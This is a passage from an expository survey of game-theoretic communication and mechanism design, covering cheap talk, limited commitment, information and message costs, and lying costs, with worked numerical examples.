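Babichenko and colleagues also give an example in which two messages are enough but neither simply recommends an action. Two states, 0 and 1, are equally likely, and the receiver has four actions. Each cell lists the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| Action | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 3 | 3, −5 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | −2, −2 |
| 3 | −2, −2 | 2, 2 |
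| 4 | 3, −5 | −1, 3 |

A committed sender uses a "low" message, after which the receiver believes state 1 has probability one quarter, and a "high" message, after which the receiver believes it has probability three quarters. The receiver takes action 2 after "low" and action 3 after "high", and the sender's average payoff is 1. To follow this rule, the sender must say "high" a quarter of the time in state 0. Without commitment the sender wouldn't do this, because in that state the sender gets −2 from saying "high" and 2 from saying "low".

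The receiver can make the sender willing to randomise by randomising too. After "low" the receiver is indifferent between actions 1 and 2, and after "high" between 3 and 4. If the receiver tosses a coin between the two actions in each case, both messages give the sender ½ in both states, so the sender is willing to randomise as before. No equilibrium gives the sender more than ½. All four actions occur, although there are only two messages. This is why the first section counted lotteries over actions, and not actions, for cheap talk.

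Although the sender needs few messages, its best equilibrium can be hard to find. With commitment, the sender's best rule is the solution to a linear program, which computers solve quickly. For cheap talk, Babichenko and colleagues proved that even getting within a certain fixed distance of the best payoff is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P equals NP. Deciding whether the sender can do better than by revealing nothing is also NP-hard. The best equilibrium is easy to find if the receiver has only two actions, or if the number of states is fixed and only the number of actions grows.

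### A bystander who needs a third message

The theorem for one agent fails when another agent's payoff also matters. Bester and Strausz (2000) showed this in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle* with an example whose payoffs Evans and Reiche report. A principal chooses a number $y$. Agent 1 is equally likely to be either of two types. The first type's ideal $y$ is 0.5 and the second's is 1.5, while the principal's ideal is 0 with the first type and 2 with the second. The principal and agent 1 each lose the square of the distance between $y$ and their ideal. Agent 2 has no private information and takes no action, but loses $10(1-y)^2$.

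With three messages, there is an equilibrium in which each type sends "middle" half of the time, and the rest of the time the first type sends "low" and the second sends "high".

| Message | Sent by | $y$ | Principal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | First type | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −10 |
| Middle | Both types | 1 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| High | Second type | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −10 |
| Average | | | −0.5 | −0.25 | −5 |

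The principal does best by choosing the average of its two possible ideals, weighted by their probabilities. This is 0 after "low", 2 after "high", and 1 after "middle", which leaves both types equally likely. The first type's ideal of 0.5 is halfway between 0 and 1, so this type loses 0.25 with either "low" or "middle" and would lose 2.25 with "high". The second type's ideal is halfway between 1 and 2. It is indifferent between "middle" and "high" and would lose 2.25 with "low", so nobody gains by deviating.

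Suppose there are only two messages, and they lead to different decisions. The principal's decision is always twice the probability of the second type, so by Bayes plausibility the decisions average 1. The first type will randomise only if 0.5 is halfway between the two decisions, so they must add up to 1. Since neither decision can be negative, neither can exceed 1, and they can average 1 only if the higher one is 1 and the lower one never occurs. For the second type to randomise, the decisions would have to add up to 3, which similar reasoning rules out because neither can exceed 2. So neither type randomises between different decisions, and agent 1 reveals either the type completely or nothing.

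| Equilibrium | Principal | Each type of agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages, nothing revealed | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Two messages, type revealed | 0 | −0.25 | −10 |
| Three messages | −0.5 | −0.25 | −5 |

Using three messages is better for the principal than revealing nothing, and better for agent 2 than revealing the type. If agent 2 can refuse any arrangement worth less than −5, for example, the principal gets −0.5 with three messages but only −1 with two.

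The three-message payoffs are exactly halfway between those in the other two rows. A public coin toss could therefore replace the third message, with agent 1 revealing the type after heads and nothing after tails. The re-weighting argument likewise splits any equilibrium with one informed sender and finitely many messages into a lottery over equilibria that each use no more messages than there are types.

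### Counting the payoffs that have to match

The example also shows why the one-agent theorem covers only efficient equilibria. Without agent 2, full revelation is better for the principal than the three-message equilibrium and just as good for both types, so two messages are enough to match or improve on it. But two messages can't give the principal exactly −0.5.

Heumann's bounds from the first section ($|T|+N$ messages for $|T|$ types and $N$ receivers, or one fewer for efficient payoffs) fit both versions of the example, and the geometry of the previous section explains them. Each message can be described by its posterior, which takes $|T|-1$ numbers, and by each receiver's average payoff after it, which takes $N$ more. The sender's payoffs require no further numbers, because re-weighting leaves them unchanged. Carathéodory's theorem in $|T|-1+N$ dimensions then gives $|T|+N$ messages.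 An efficient combination needs one fewer message because it lies on the boundary of the region that re-weighting can reach.

When the principal is the only receiver, $N$ is 1, and with two types, achieving the efficient payoffs requires two messages and achieving all payoffs requires three. Agent 2 takes no action but still counts as a second receiver, so achieving the efficient payoffs can require three messages.

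If the principal and agent 2 can pay each other before agent 1 sends a message, only the sum of their payoffs matters. In the example, the sum is −5.5 with three messages and −1 if agent 1 reveals nothing. Agent 2 could pay the principal 2 to accept the uninformative equilibrium, leaving the principal with 1 and agent 2 with −2, which is better for both than the equilibrium with three messages. Evans and Reiche prove that such payments restore the theorem whenever just one agent has private information, because there is again only one payoff to match besides those of the agent's types.

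### Two informed senders

Payments don't restore the theorem when two agents have private information. In an example by Evans and Reiche, each of two agents is type a or b with equal probability. The principal can take a decision tailored to both types, which is worth 1 if correct and −1 if wrong about agent 1. The principal can instead take a cautious decision, which depends only on agent 2's type and is worth ¾ if correct.

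When the principal tailors the decision, both types of agent 2 want the principal to think they are type b. Agent 2 is honest only if the principal is cautious often enough, because a cautious decision based on a lie leaves agent 2 much worse off. But the principal is cautious only when unsure about agent 1, so agent 2 is honest only if agent 1 withholds some information.

With three messages, agent 1 can reveal the type half the time and send an uninformative message otherwise. The three players' payoffs then add up to 1.625 on average. With two messages, agent 1 can withhold information only by making one of them ambiguous. In the best such equilibrium, agent 1 says "a" whenever the type is a and a seventh of the time when it is b. This is less efficient because the principal must now be cautious whenever the type is a, and the total falls to about 1.57.

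Heumann proved that no bound on the number of messages holds in general when two informed senders send messages simultaneously. The re-weighting argument fails here because each sender's payoff depends on what the other says. Making agent 1's "won't say" message rarer would leave the principal's posterior after that message unchanged, but it would change agent 2's incentives to be honest.

### Letting a device blur the report

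A single agent can always be honest if the principal sees only a randomly altered version of the report. In the example of the novice and the expert, the worker could report to a device that always passes on "expert" but changes half of the "novice" reports to "expert". The employer would then be as uncertain as in the equilibrium in which novices randomised, and would choose the same speeds, but novices would no longer have to randomise.

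The device can also improve on the old result. In the best version that Bester and Strausz found, it changes about 20 percent of "novice" reports to "expert", and the employer gets about 28.7 instead of 27.5. The speeds are 5 and about 13.3, and the wages are about 6.0 and 31.2. A novice gains 1 when the device passes on "novice" and loses 4 when it changes the report to "expert", so the average gain is zero. A novice who could choose the message directly would always choose "novice", but with the device the agent has to accept only the mixture as a whole.

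Bester and Strausz show that if the types can be ranked by how burdensome they find the principal's demands, the device never needs more than $2|T|-1$ outgoing messages. It often needs only $|T|$. The messages beyond $|T|$ correspond to extra constraints, as in constrained information design.

### Types go in, beliefs come out

That work covers only a single interaction. Doval and Skreta's *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* extends the approach to relationships of any length, in which the designer can commit to the current period's mechanism but not to later ones. In their mechanisms, the agent privately reports a type, and the mechanism publicly outputs a posterior belief about the agent's type.

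Let $\beta(\mu\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the mechanism announces belief $\mu$ after a report of type $\theta$. A second rule, $\alpha$, uses only the announced belief to select this period's outcome, possibly at random. Each announced belief must be the one Bayes' rule gives when the agent reports honestly, so the announced beliefs satisfy Bayes plausibility. The agent must also be willing to take part and to report honestly, and the designer must be willing to choose the mechanism in every period. An ordinary direct mechanism is the special case in which the announced belief always puts probability one on the reported type.

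Doval and Skreta illustrate this with a seller of a durable good who deals with one buyer over two periods. Suppose the buyer values the good at either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and a payment in the second period is worth 90 percent of one in the first. A seller who could commit to a price for both periods would charge 300 and earn 150 on average.

If the seller learns the buyer's type in the first period, anyone who hasn't bought by the second period must have the low value and pays 100. A high-value buyer could gain $0.9\times200=180$ by pretending to have the low value and waiting, so the seller can charge at most 120 in the first period. The seller then earns only 105 per buyer.

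A mechanism that reveals less earns the seller more. When a buyer reports the high value, it announces "certainly high" half of the time and "high with probability one third" otherwise. When a buyer reports the low value, it always announces "high with probability one third". Buyers who get the first announcement pay 300 at once, and the others wait. In the second period, all the remaining buyers would pay 100 and a third of them would pay 300. Either price therefore brings in an expected 100 per remaining buyer, so charging 300 is a best choice. High-value buyers face a price of 300 whatever they report, so they have no reason to lie. The seller earns $75+0.9\times75=142.50$ per buyer, only 7.50 less than with full commitment.

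Doval and Skreta prove that every equilibrium outcome can be reproduced by an equilibrium in which the agent always takes part and reports honestly. Considering only these equilibria is therefore "without loss" in the strongest sense. Infinitely many beliefs could be announced, but with finitely many types, finitely many announcements are enough to reproduce the payoffs.

The theorem lets both players see a public random draw in every period, because an old mechanism might have used two messages that led to the same belief but to different behaviour later on. The draw makes it possible to distinguish between them when the announced belief is the same. Doval and Skreta explain in an earlier version why the mechanism announces beliefs rather than recommending actions. If the relationship has no last period, a recommendation about the future would have to refer to later mechanisms, which would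 themselves consist of recommendations about even later periods.

Separating what the agent reports from what the designer sees can also change which way of selling is best. Earlier research assumed that the seller sees the buyer's message directly, and concluded that posting a price is the best way to sell a durable good over two periods. Doval and Skreta show that a seller with a more general mechanism can earn strictly more by combining posted prices with a form of rationing.

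Their approach still requires some commitment. The mechanism must keep the report from the designer, who would otherwise act on it as the employer did. The announcement must also be public. If only the designer saw it, the designer would have private information too, and could reveal it through the choice of the next mechanism. Doval and Skreta leave open what is possible in that case.

### When commitment adds nothing

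In some problems, the designer or sender does equally well without commitment. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) relates this to how the principal's payoff changes when the principal departs slightly from the best rule. The school in the first section already gives weak graduates as many As as the employer will tolerate. If it gave any more, the employer would hire nobody, so the school's payoff is discontinuous at its best rule.

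Hancart proves that commitment has no value if the agent has finitely many pure strategies and the principal's payoff is continuous at the best mechanism. The proof assumes that the principal's payoff is linear in the agent's probabilities and concave in the mechanism. It uses a fixed-point theorem to find a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other and give the principal the payoff available with commitment.

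The lobby group from the section on persuasion shows why the number of strategies must be finite. Its payoff changes smoothly with the politician's belief, but the politician can choose any policy between 0 and 1. Suppose the state $\omega$ is either 0 or 1, and the group's ideal policy is $0.6\,\omega+0.8$. With commitment, the group reveals the state. Without commitment, it would claim that the state is 1 even when it is 0, because its ideal policy in state 0 is 0.8, which is closer to 1 than to 0, and the politician would learn nothing.

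One of Hancart's examples shows that commitment can be valuable even when the agent has hard evidence. Suppose a foundation awards small, medium or large grants, and 60 percent of applicants have another sponsor. Those with a sponsor can prove it or keep quiet, while the others have nothing to disclose. The foundation wants to give large grants to applicants without a sponsor and small ones to the rest. The small, medium and large grants are worth 0, 0.7 and 1 to an applicant with a sponsor.

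| Grant | Foundation's payoff, no sponsor | Foundation's payoff, sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | −0.1 |
| Large | 5 | −1 |

Without commitment, the foundation would give a small grant to anyone who disclosed a sponsor, so nobody would disclose one unless everyone got small grants anyway. The best it can do is give everyone a medium grant, for an average payoff of 1.54. With commitment, it can promise a medium grant to applicants who disclose a sponsor, and give the others a large grant with probability 0.7 and a small one otherwise. Applicants with a sponsor are then just willing to disclose it, and the foundation gets 1.58. If silence became slightly more attractive, none of them would disclose, so the payoff is again discontinuous at the best rule.

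Verifiable evidence can also replace commitment for a sender who gathers information in private. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) studies a sender who designs experiments and then decides which results to disclose, but can't falsify them. The receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender was able to run, so can't tell whether the sender is hiding results. Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can still get the full persuasion payoff if the sender can always run at least one experiment and there is a *punishing action*. This is an action that the receiver would take under some belief and that the sender never prefers to the actions in the persuasion solution. Such an action always exists if the sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state.

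In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer adopts it if the probability that it is good is at least ¾. A sender with commitment can get it adopted two thirds of the time. Now suppose the sender can run one test with probability ½, two with probability ¼, three with probability ⅛, and so on. A good product always passes the test, and a bad one passes one time in five. The sender repeats the test and discloses a pass if it has one. If the customer knew that the sender had run only one test, a pass would raise the probability that the product is good to ⅚. But the customer knows that the sender may have tried several times, which raises a bad product's chance of at least one pass to ⅓. A disclosed pass therefore raises the probability that the product is good to exactly ¾, so the customer adopts. Good products are always adopted and bad ones a third of the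 time, as with commitment.

The sender makes the test stricter than a committed sender would, to offset the customer's suspicion that it is hiding failures. The sender still needs only two kinds of disclosure, a pass or a fail. In this example, the result depends on the sender always being able to run a test. If a sender with a good product sometimes had no test to show, the sender could get the full persuasion payoff only if the customer adopted without evidence. But then senders with bad products would also disclose nothing.

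## Costs borne by a sender who has committed to a rule

So far, a committed sender has paid nothing for its signal, but running forensic tests and preparing reports cost money. The cost of a test is an *information cost*, which depends on how much the signal reveals, whatever its messages are called. Information costs reinforce the result that one message per recommended action is enough, because a signal that only recommends actions reveals no more than the signal it replaces, and so costs no more. The cost of preparing a report is a *message cost*, which depends on which message the sender sends and possibly on the state. Message costs can overturn the result, because two messages that lead to the same action may cost different amounts.

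Relabelling messages can distinguish an information cost from a message cost. Suppose a laboratory starts writing "positive" instead of "match", or divides its matches at random between a blue form and a white one. Its reports are as informative as before, so an information cost stays the same, but a message cost may change. In *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, Cheng and Kim (2024) study measures that stay the same under both kinds of change. They prove that a smooth measure of this kind never ranks a less informative signal above a more informative one, provided that the measure does not rise when the sender replaces one message with another in a small share of cases, chosen without regard to the state.

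### Paying for what a signal reveals

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in *Costly Persuasion*, add information costs to their earlier model. Their main example makes the cost proportional to the expected fall in entropy, this time with natural logarithms:

$$H(\mu)=-\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\ln\mu(\omega).$$

If the cost factor is $k$ and we measure the fall from the prior, the sender's payoff at posterior $\mu$ becomes

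$$\hat v_c(\mu)=\hat v(\mu)-k\,[H(\mu_0)-H(\mu)].$$

The average of $\hat v_c$ over the posteriors is the sender's old payoff minus the cost of the signal. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) describes such a cost as a sum over posteriors, with the cost of each weighted by the probability of that posterior. The posterior therefore still determines the payoff, and the best attainable payoff is the concave closure of $\hat v_c$ at the prior.

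Gentzkow and Kamenica don't want the cost to depend on the prior, since a drug trial costs the same whatever people believed beforehand. They therefore measure the fall in entropy for an imaginary observer who starts from a fixed reference belief $\mu^*$. When the receiver's posterior is $\mu$, Bayes' rule gives the observer's posterior as

$$\tilde\mu(\omega)=\frac{\mu(\omega)\,\mu^*(\omega)/\mu_0(\omega)}{r(\mu)},\qquad r(\mu)=\sum_{\omega}\mu(\omega)\,\frac{\mu^*(\omega)}{\mu_0(\omega)}.$$

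The observer also expects each message $r(\mu)$ times as often as the sender does, so the adjusted payoff is

$$\hat v_c(\mu)=\hat v(\mu)-k\,r(\mu)\,[H(\mu^*)-H(\tilde\mu)].$$

This too depends only on the posterior, so the graphical method still works.

In the prosecutor example, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. With a reference belief of one half and $k=2$, the investigation that was best when information was free still leads to 60 convictions, but it now has a cost equal to the value of 51 convictions. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that gives the incriminating result for about 76 percent of the guilty and 33 percent of the innocent, which leads to 46 convictions at a cost of 20. (The 2013 paper leaves out the factor $r(\mu)$ and therefore gets 43 convictions.) When $k$ exceeds about 10.2, the prosecutor does best not to investigate.

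When information is free, the judge is certain of innocence whenever she acquits. When it is costly, she still assigns guilt a probability of about 0.13 when she acquits. Entropy falls more and more steeply as a belief approaches certainty, so the sender's cost rises fastest as the signal removes the judge's last doubts.

The judge still reaches 70 just verdicts in 100. In other problems, an information cost can hurt the receiver, most obviously when both sides want the same thing. It can also help the receiver. Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a case in which the state has two parts. When information is free, the sender reveals only the part that matters less to the receiver. A small cost leads the sender to reveal something about the other part.

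### Why both reductions survive

Merging messages that lead to the same action averages their posteriors. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is at least the average entropy:

$$H\Big(\sum_m w_m\mu_m\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_m w_m H(\mu_m),$$

where $w_m$ is the share of the merged cases that used to produce message $m$. The same holds for the imaginary observer's posteriors. Merging therefore leaves more uncertainty and never raises the cost. If the old posteriors differed, it strictly lowers the cost.

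The laboratory that reported strong matches, partial matches and no match got 45 convictions per 100 defendants. With $k=1$ and a reference belief of one half, its three-way report costs the equivalent of 43 convictions. Reporting both kinds of match as "match" lowers the cost to 41 and leads to the same 45 convictions, so the prosecutor's net gain rises from 2 to 4. A straightforward signal still reproduces every outcome, but it may now be worth more to the sender than the signal it replaces.

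The bound by the number of states survives too, because the posterior still determines the sender's payoff.

An information cost can even treat good and bad news differently. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, gives the example of a drug company that has to treat the patients who don't recover in its trial with existing drugs, which makes bad news more expensive. Jiang's cost uses

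$$H(\mu)=C_g\,\mu\ln\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}+C_b\,(1-\mu)\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

in place of entropy, where $\mu$ is the probability of the good state, and $C_g$ and $C_b$ are the costs of drawing good and bad news. This function is also concave, so more informative experiments cost more. Since the receiver in Jiang's model has two actions and follows a threshold rule, experiments with two possible results are enough. The company pays for what happens to its patients, not for the words in its report.

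### Paying for the message itself

Gentzkow and Kamenica mention a cost that their model excludes. With two states, $L$ and $R$, and two messages, $l$ and $r$, a signal $\pi$ costs $\pi(l\mid L)+\pi(r\mid R)$. Sending $l$ in state $L$ and $r$ in state $R$ reveals the state at a cost of 2. Swapping the messages reveals just as much and costs nothing. This is a message cost, because the sender in effect pays for sending $l$ in state $L$ and $r$ in state $R$.

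With such costs, one message per action may not be enough. This example is not from the literature. Suppose 60 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half, and each conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor. The prosecutor has committed to a rule for submitting either a full file ($m_1$) or a summary ($m_2$). The full file is ready if the defendant is guilty, but takes a lot of work to assemble if there is little evidence. The summary takes some work only when there is a lot of evidence to condense.

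| Document | Cost if guilty | Cost if innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Full file ($m_1$) | 0 | 1 |
| Summary ($m_2$) | 0.25 | 0 |

The prosecutor has to submit one of them. If saying nothing were possible and free, the judge would convict everyone on the prior alone. Four possible rules compare as follows, per 100 defendants.

| Rule | Convictions | Cost | Prosecutor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file for everyone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
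| Full file for the guilty, summary for the innocent | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Summary for everyone | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| Summary for the innocent and 40 of the guilty, full file for the other 20 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Under the last rule, a judge who sees a summary considers guilt and innocence equally likely and convicts. A judge who sees a full file is sure of guilt and also convicts. The prosecutor gets an average of 0.9 per defendant.

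A rule with only one conviction message gives the prosecutor at most 0.85 on average. If only the summary leads to conviction, the prosecutor gets at most 0.75 from a guilty defendant and at most 1 from an innocent one, for an average of at most $0.6\times0.75+0.4\times1=0.85$. If only the full file leads to conviction, the prosecutor gets at most 1 from a guilty defendant and nothing from an innocent one, for an average of at most 0.6.

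The merging argument still shows that the judge would convict after a merger, but no longer that the prosecutor's payoff stays the same, because each document is cheaper for some defendants. Replacing the 20 full files with summaries adds 5 to the cost, and replacing the 80 summaries with full files adds 30.

The best rule here uses two messages, no more than the judge's two actions. With more states, the best rule can use more messages than there are actions. If a court had three forms, each free for one kind of offence and expensive for the other two, a prosecutor dealing only with guilty defendants would use all three to get the same verdict.

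The prosecutor's rule also depends on commitment. Without commitment, the prosecutor would submit a full file for every guilty defendant, because a full file gets the same verdict as a summary and costs less. The judge could then infer from a summary that the defendant is innocent.

### The closure and the number of states

With message costs, the sender has a separate payoff function for each message. If message $m$ costs $c(m\mid\omega)$ in state $\omega$, the sender's payoff from sending it and producing posterior $\mu$ is

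$$\hat v_m(\mu)=\hat v(\mu)-\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)\,c(m\mid\omega).$$

Let $\mu$ be the probability of guilt. In the example, when $\mu$ is at least one half, the full file is worth $\mu$ and the summary is worth $1-\mu/4$. When $\mu$ is below one half, the judge acquits, so the full file is worth $-(1-\mu)$ and the summary is worth $-\mu/4$.

The concave closure of the higher of the two functions at each $\mu$ runs in straight lines through three points: a payoff of 0 at $\mu=0$ (a summary), 0.875 at $\mu=0.5$ (a summary) and 1 at $\mu=1$ (a full file). The prior of 0.6 is one fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1, so the closure there, which is the payoff of the best rule, is $0.8\times0.875+0.2\times1=0.9$.

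The closure can overstate the prosecutor's best payoff. Suppose only 30 defendants in 100 are guilty. The closure is then 0.525, which requires posteriors of 0 and 0.5, both produced by a summary. But a single document can produce only one posterior. With one kind of summary, the prosecutor's best option is to submit full files for the guilty and summaries for the innocent, for a payoff of 0.3. If the summary came in two colours at the same cost, the prosecutor could use blue for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, and white for the other 40. The judge would convict everyone with a blue summary, giving 60 convictions at a total cost of 7.5, or a net payoff of 0.525 per defendant.

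Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2023), in *Signaling with Commitment*, prove this in general for a committed sender whose messages directly affect payoffs. If each message can produce only one posterior, the best payoff may be below the closure and need not be concave in the prior. If the sender can add free messages to the costly ones, the best payoff again equals the closure.

In the main example, an organisation receives grievances and can dismiss them or provide a costly remedy. Donors and other outsiders learn only which of the two it did, and retaliate if they think it probably handled the case wrongly. Suppose that dismissing a case is worth 1 to the organisation and remedying it 0, that retaliation lowers its payoff by 0.5, and that 60 of every 100 grievances are invalid. Outsiders tolerate a dismissal only if the grievance was at least 80 percent likely to be invalid. If the organisation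 dismisses everything, outsiders retaliate every time and its average payoff is 0.5. It does better to commit to remedying 25 of the 40 valid grievances. It then dismisses 75 cases, of which 60 are invalid. This is just enough to prevent retaliation, so its average payoff rises to 0.75.

If the organisation could also publish findings, it would dismiss all 100 cases, declare 25 of the valid grievances valid, and accept retaliation for those 25. Its payoff would rise to 0.875, and nobody would get a remedy. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr suggest this as a reason, other than privacy, for confidentiality rules.

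The bound on the number of messages does not require duplicates. Fixing the posterior that each message produces also fixes that message's average cost per use, so Aybas and Turkel's argument for discarding surplus messages applies. A committed sender therefore needs no more messages than states, even when messages are costly. Duplicates may change which messages are best and how much they achieve, as the two colours of summary did, but the prosecutor used two messages in either case.

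### Replacing costly messages with honest reports

A theorem in the web appendix to *Bayesian Persuasion* seems to contradict the example. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider games in which a sender privately observes the result $s$ of a signal, then chooses a message $m$ at a cost $c(m\mid s)$. These include cheap talk, where the cost is constant, and job-market signalling, where education costs less for abler workers. They call such a game an *honest mechanism* if reporting the true result has some constant cost $k$ and any other report has infinite cost. The theorem is that for any payoff a sender gets in one of these games, some honest mechanism gives the same payoff.

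The proof merges all messages that lead to the same action into one, in which the sender recommends that action. It then sets $k$ equal to the average message cost in the old game, a step that Kamenica and Gentzkow write out in their 2009 working paper. The receiver acts as before and the sender's average cost is the same, so the sender's payoff doesn't change.

The prosecutor's best rule can be turned into a game of this kind. Suppose the prosecutor learns from an investigation only which document the rule requires. The prosecutor is then willing to submit that document, since both documents lead to conviction and the required one has the lower expected cost. The proof replaces this game with one in which the prosecutor always reports "convict" at a cost of 0.1, for a payoff of 0.9. But no such report exists at the original prices, since using the summary for everyone costs 0.15 and using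 the full file costs 0.4.

The theorem is correct, but its proof can use a new cost schedule, so the theorem doesn't show that one message per action is enough for a sender who has to take the costs as given.

The upper bound from the first section still holds, because the constant $k$ is never negative and removing it leaves an ordinary persuasion problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to job-market signalling. If each worker's wage equals the ability employers expect, the average wage is the same whatever employers learn. Workers as a group therefore gain nothing from signalling through education, and lose whatever they spend on it.

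This upper bound doesn't show whether message costs help or hurt a sender who can't commit to honest reporting. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages*, Nguyen and Tan (2019) study a sender who publicly designs a signal, privately sees the result, and then chooses what to report, at a cost that depends on the result. They give conditions under which the sender reveals everything it has learned. The sender's lack of commitment then amounts to a communication cost that it incurs to make its reports believable.

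## Costs of misreporting when the sender chooses what to say

A sender that has committed to a messaging rule doesn't need to be deterred from lying, so message costs affect only the cost of carrying out the rule. When the sender chooses a message after learning its type, message costs also determine which lies are worth telling. If lying costs some types more than others, a designer may be able to get the outcome she wants only if some types lie, even when there is a message for every type.

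Suppose a person is of type 1, 2 or 3, and a designer can give them $x$ or $y$. Every type values $y$ at 1 more than $x$. Reporting one's true type or a lower one is free, overstating by one step costs 0.4, and overstating by two steps costs 1.5. The designer wants type 1 to get $x$ and the others to get $y$, and she can't use payments.

If everyone is to be honest, she has to give $y$ to those who report 2 or 3. But type 1 will then claim to be type 2, because the false report costs 0.4 and $y$ is worth 1. Suppose she instead gives $y$ only to those who report 3. The gains, net of the cost of the report, are then as follows.

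| Type | Reports 1 | Reports 2 | Reports 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Type 2 lies and pays 0.4, type 1 doesn't find the bigger lie worthwhile, and everyone gets what the designer intended.

In Myerson's simulation argument, the designer would change each "2" to "3" for the reporter, so that type 2 could be honest. Type 1 could then get $y$ with a lie that costs 0.4, whereas the old rule required a lie that costs 1.5. Sparing type 2 the cost of lying therefore removes what distinguished it from type 1.

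The successful rule uses only "1" and "3", so the number of messages is not the problem. In any such mechanism where each type always sends the same message, the types use at most as many messages as there are types. But the designer can no longer assume that each type should send the message named after it.

### From impossible lies to expensive ones

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies the extreme case in which every lie is either costless or impossible. Its example, reproduced in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017), works like the earlier one, in which job applicants could pass for one level above their own. Type 1 can report 1 or 2, type 2 can report 2 or 3, and type 3 can report only 3. To give $x$ to type 1 alone, the designer again needs type 2 to pose as type 3.

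Green and Laffont found that the revelation principle holds in their model under a *nested range condition*, which requires that if type $a$ can pass for type $b$, and $b$ can pass for $c$, then $a$ can pass for $c$. Anyone who can pass for $b$ could then already send whatever $b$ sends, so the designer creates no new opportunities by sending it on $b$'s behalf. The condition holds for shoppers who can pretend to have arrived later than they did but not earlier. It fails in the example because type 1 can pass for type 2, and type 2 for type 3, but type 1 can't pass for type 3.

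Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest that this condition may be too restrictive, so they also study rules under which people lie. They show that when some lies are impossible, payments may allow efficient trade between a buyer and a seller. A designer can therefore benefit from limits on lying even when she can no longer rely on the revelation principle.

*The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) extends the analysis to lies with any cost. Let $c(a,b)$ be the cost to type $a$ of reporting $b$, where honest reports cost nothing. Kephart's thesis gives conditions under which an honest mechanism can replace any dishonest one, whatever the outcomes are and however the types value them. The conditions must hold for all types $a$, $b$ and $x$ with $a\neq b$, and they depend on what the replacement may change.

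| | Types may end up better or worse off | Each type must be exactly as well off |
|---|---|---|
| Payments may change | $c(a,x)\le c(a,b)+c(b,x)$, or no chain of possible reports leads from $b$ to $a$ | $c(a,x)\le c(a,b)+c(b,x)$ |
| Payments may not change | $c(a,b)\ge c(a,x)$ whenever $b$ can report $x$ | Every lie is free or impossible, and the nested range condition holds |

The inequality in the top row is a triangle inequality, meaning that one big lie costs no more than two smaller ones that cover the same distance. To see why this is enough, suppose that type $b$ used to report $x$. The designer now lets $b$ report honestly but charges $c(b,x)$, the cost of the old lie, so $b$ is as well off as before. If type $a$ poses as $b$, it incurs $c(a,b)$ for the lie and pays $c(b,x)$ to the designer. By the triangle inequality, the total is at least $c(a,x)$, the cost to $a$ of reporting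 $x$, which $a$ already had no reason to do.

In the three-type example, the big lie costs 1.5 and the two small ones cost only 0.8 together, so the triangle inequality fails. If the designer charged type 2 the 0.4 that its lie used to cost, type 1 could pose as type 2 at a total cost of 0.8 and still gain 0.2. The designer can restore honest reporting by charging 0.6 for $y$, but types 2 and 3 are then worse off than under the original rule, where type 2 lied.

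Even payments don't always help. Suppose type 2 values $y$ at only 0.5 more than $x$. Giving $y$ to those who report 3 still works, because type 2 gains a net 0.1 by falsely reporting 3. An honest mechanism would have to make $y$ at least 0.6 more expensive than $x$ to keep type 1 from reporting 2, but at that price type 2 would report 1 and take $x$. If nobody could understate their type, the designer could pay people to report 1, and type 2 couldn't collect the money. That case is the exception in the top left of the table.

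If every lie is possible at some finite cost and there are no payments, the condition in the bottom left requires all of a given type's lies to cost the same. Big lies usually cost more than small ones, so a designer who can't use payments usually can't rely on the revelation principle.

### Finding the right lie

The revelation principle also saves computation, because a computer only has to check whether each type would report honestly. When misreporting is costly, the computer may also have to work out what each type should report. There are 27 ways to assign a report to each type when there are three types and three possible reports, and about $10^{26}$ when there are twenty of each.

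In *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, Kephart and Conitzer (2015) compare sixteen versions of this problem. The versions differ in whether payments are possible, whether costs can take any value, whether the designer specifies how well off each type must be, and whether there are only two outcomes or a separate one for each type. Eleven versions, including all eight with only two outcomes, are NP-complete, so they have no known fast solution, like the problem of finding the best cheap-talk equilibrium. In the five easy versions, each type gets a different outcome and the designer specifies how well off each type must be.

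Finding the best mechanism is also hard. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) shows that it is NP-hard when some lies are impossible and the revelation principle fails, even with two outcomes that all types value in the same way. The paper therefore looks for the best honest mechanism, which is easier to find but may be worse for the designer. In the three-type example, the rule that makes type 2 lie always makes the right decision. If the types are equally common and payments are impossible, an honest mechanism can make the right decision at most 80 percent of the time, for example by giving $y$ to 20 percent of those who report 1, 60 percent of those who report 2 and everyone who reports 3.

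### Inflated claims

In these examples a designer has committed to a response to each report. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds lying costs to Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, where nobody has committed to anything. The sender's type $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. The sender claims to be some type $m$, and the receiver then chooses an action $a$. In Kartik's main example all types are equally likely, and the payoffs are

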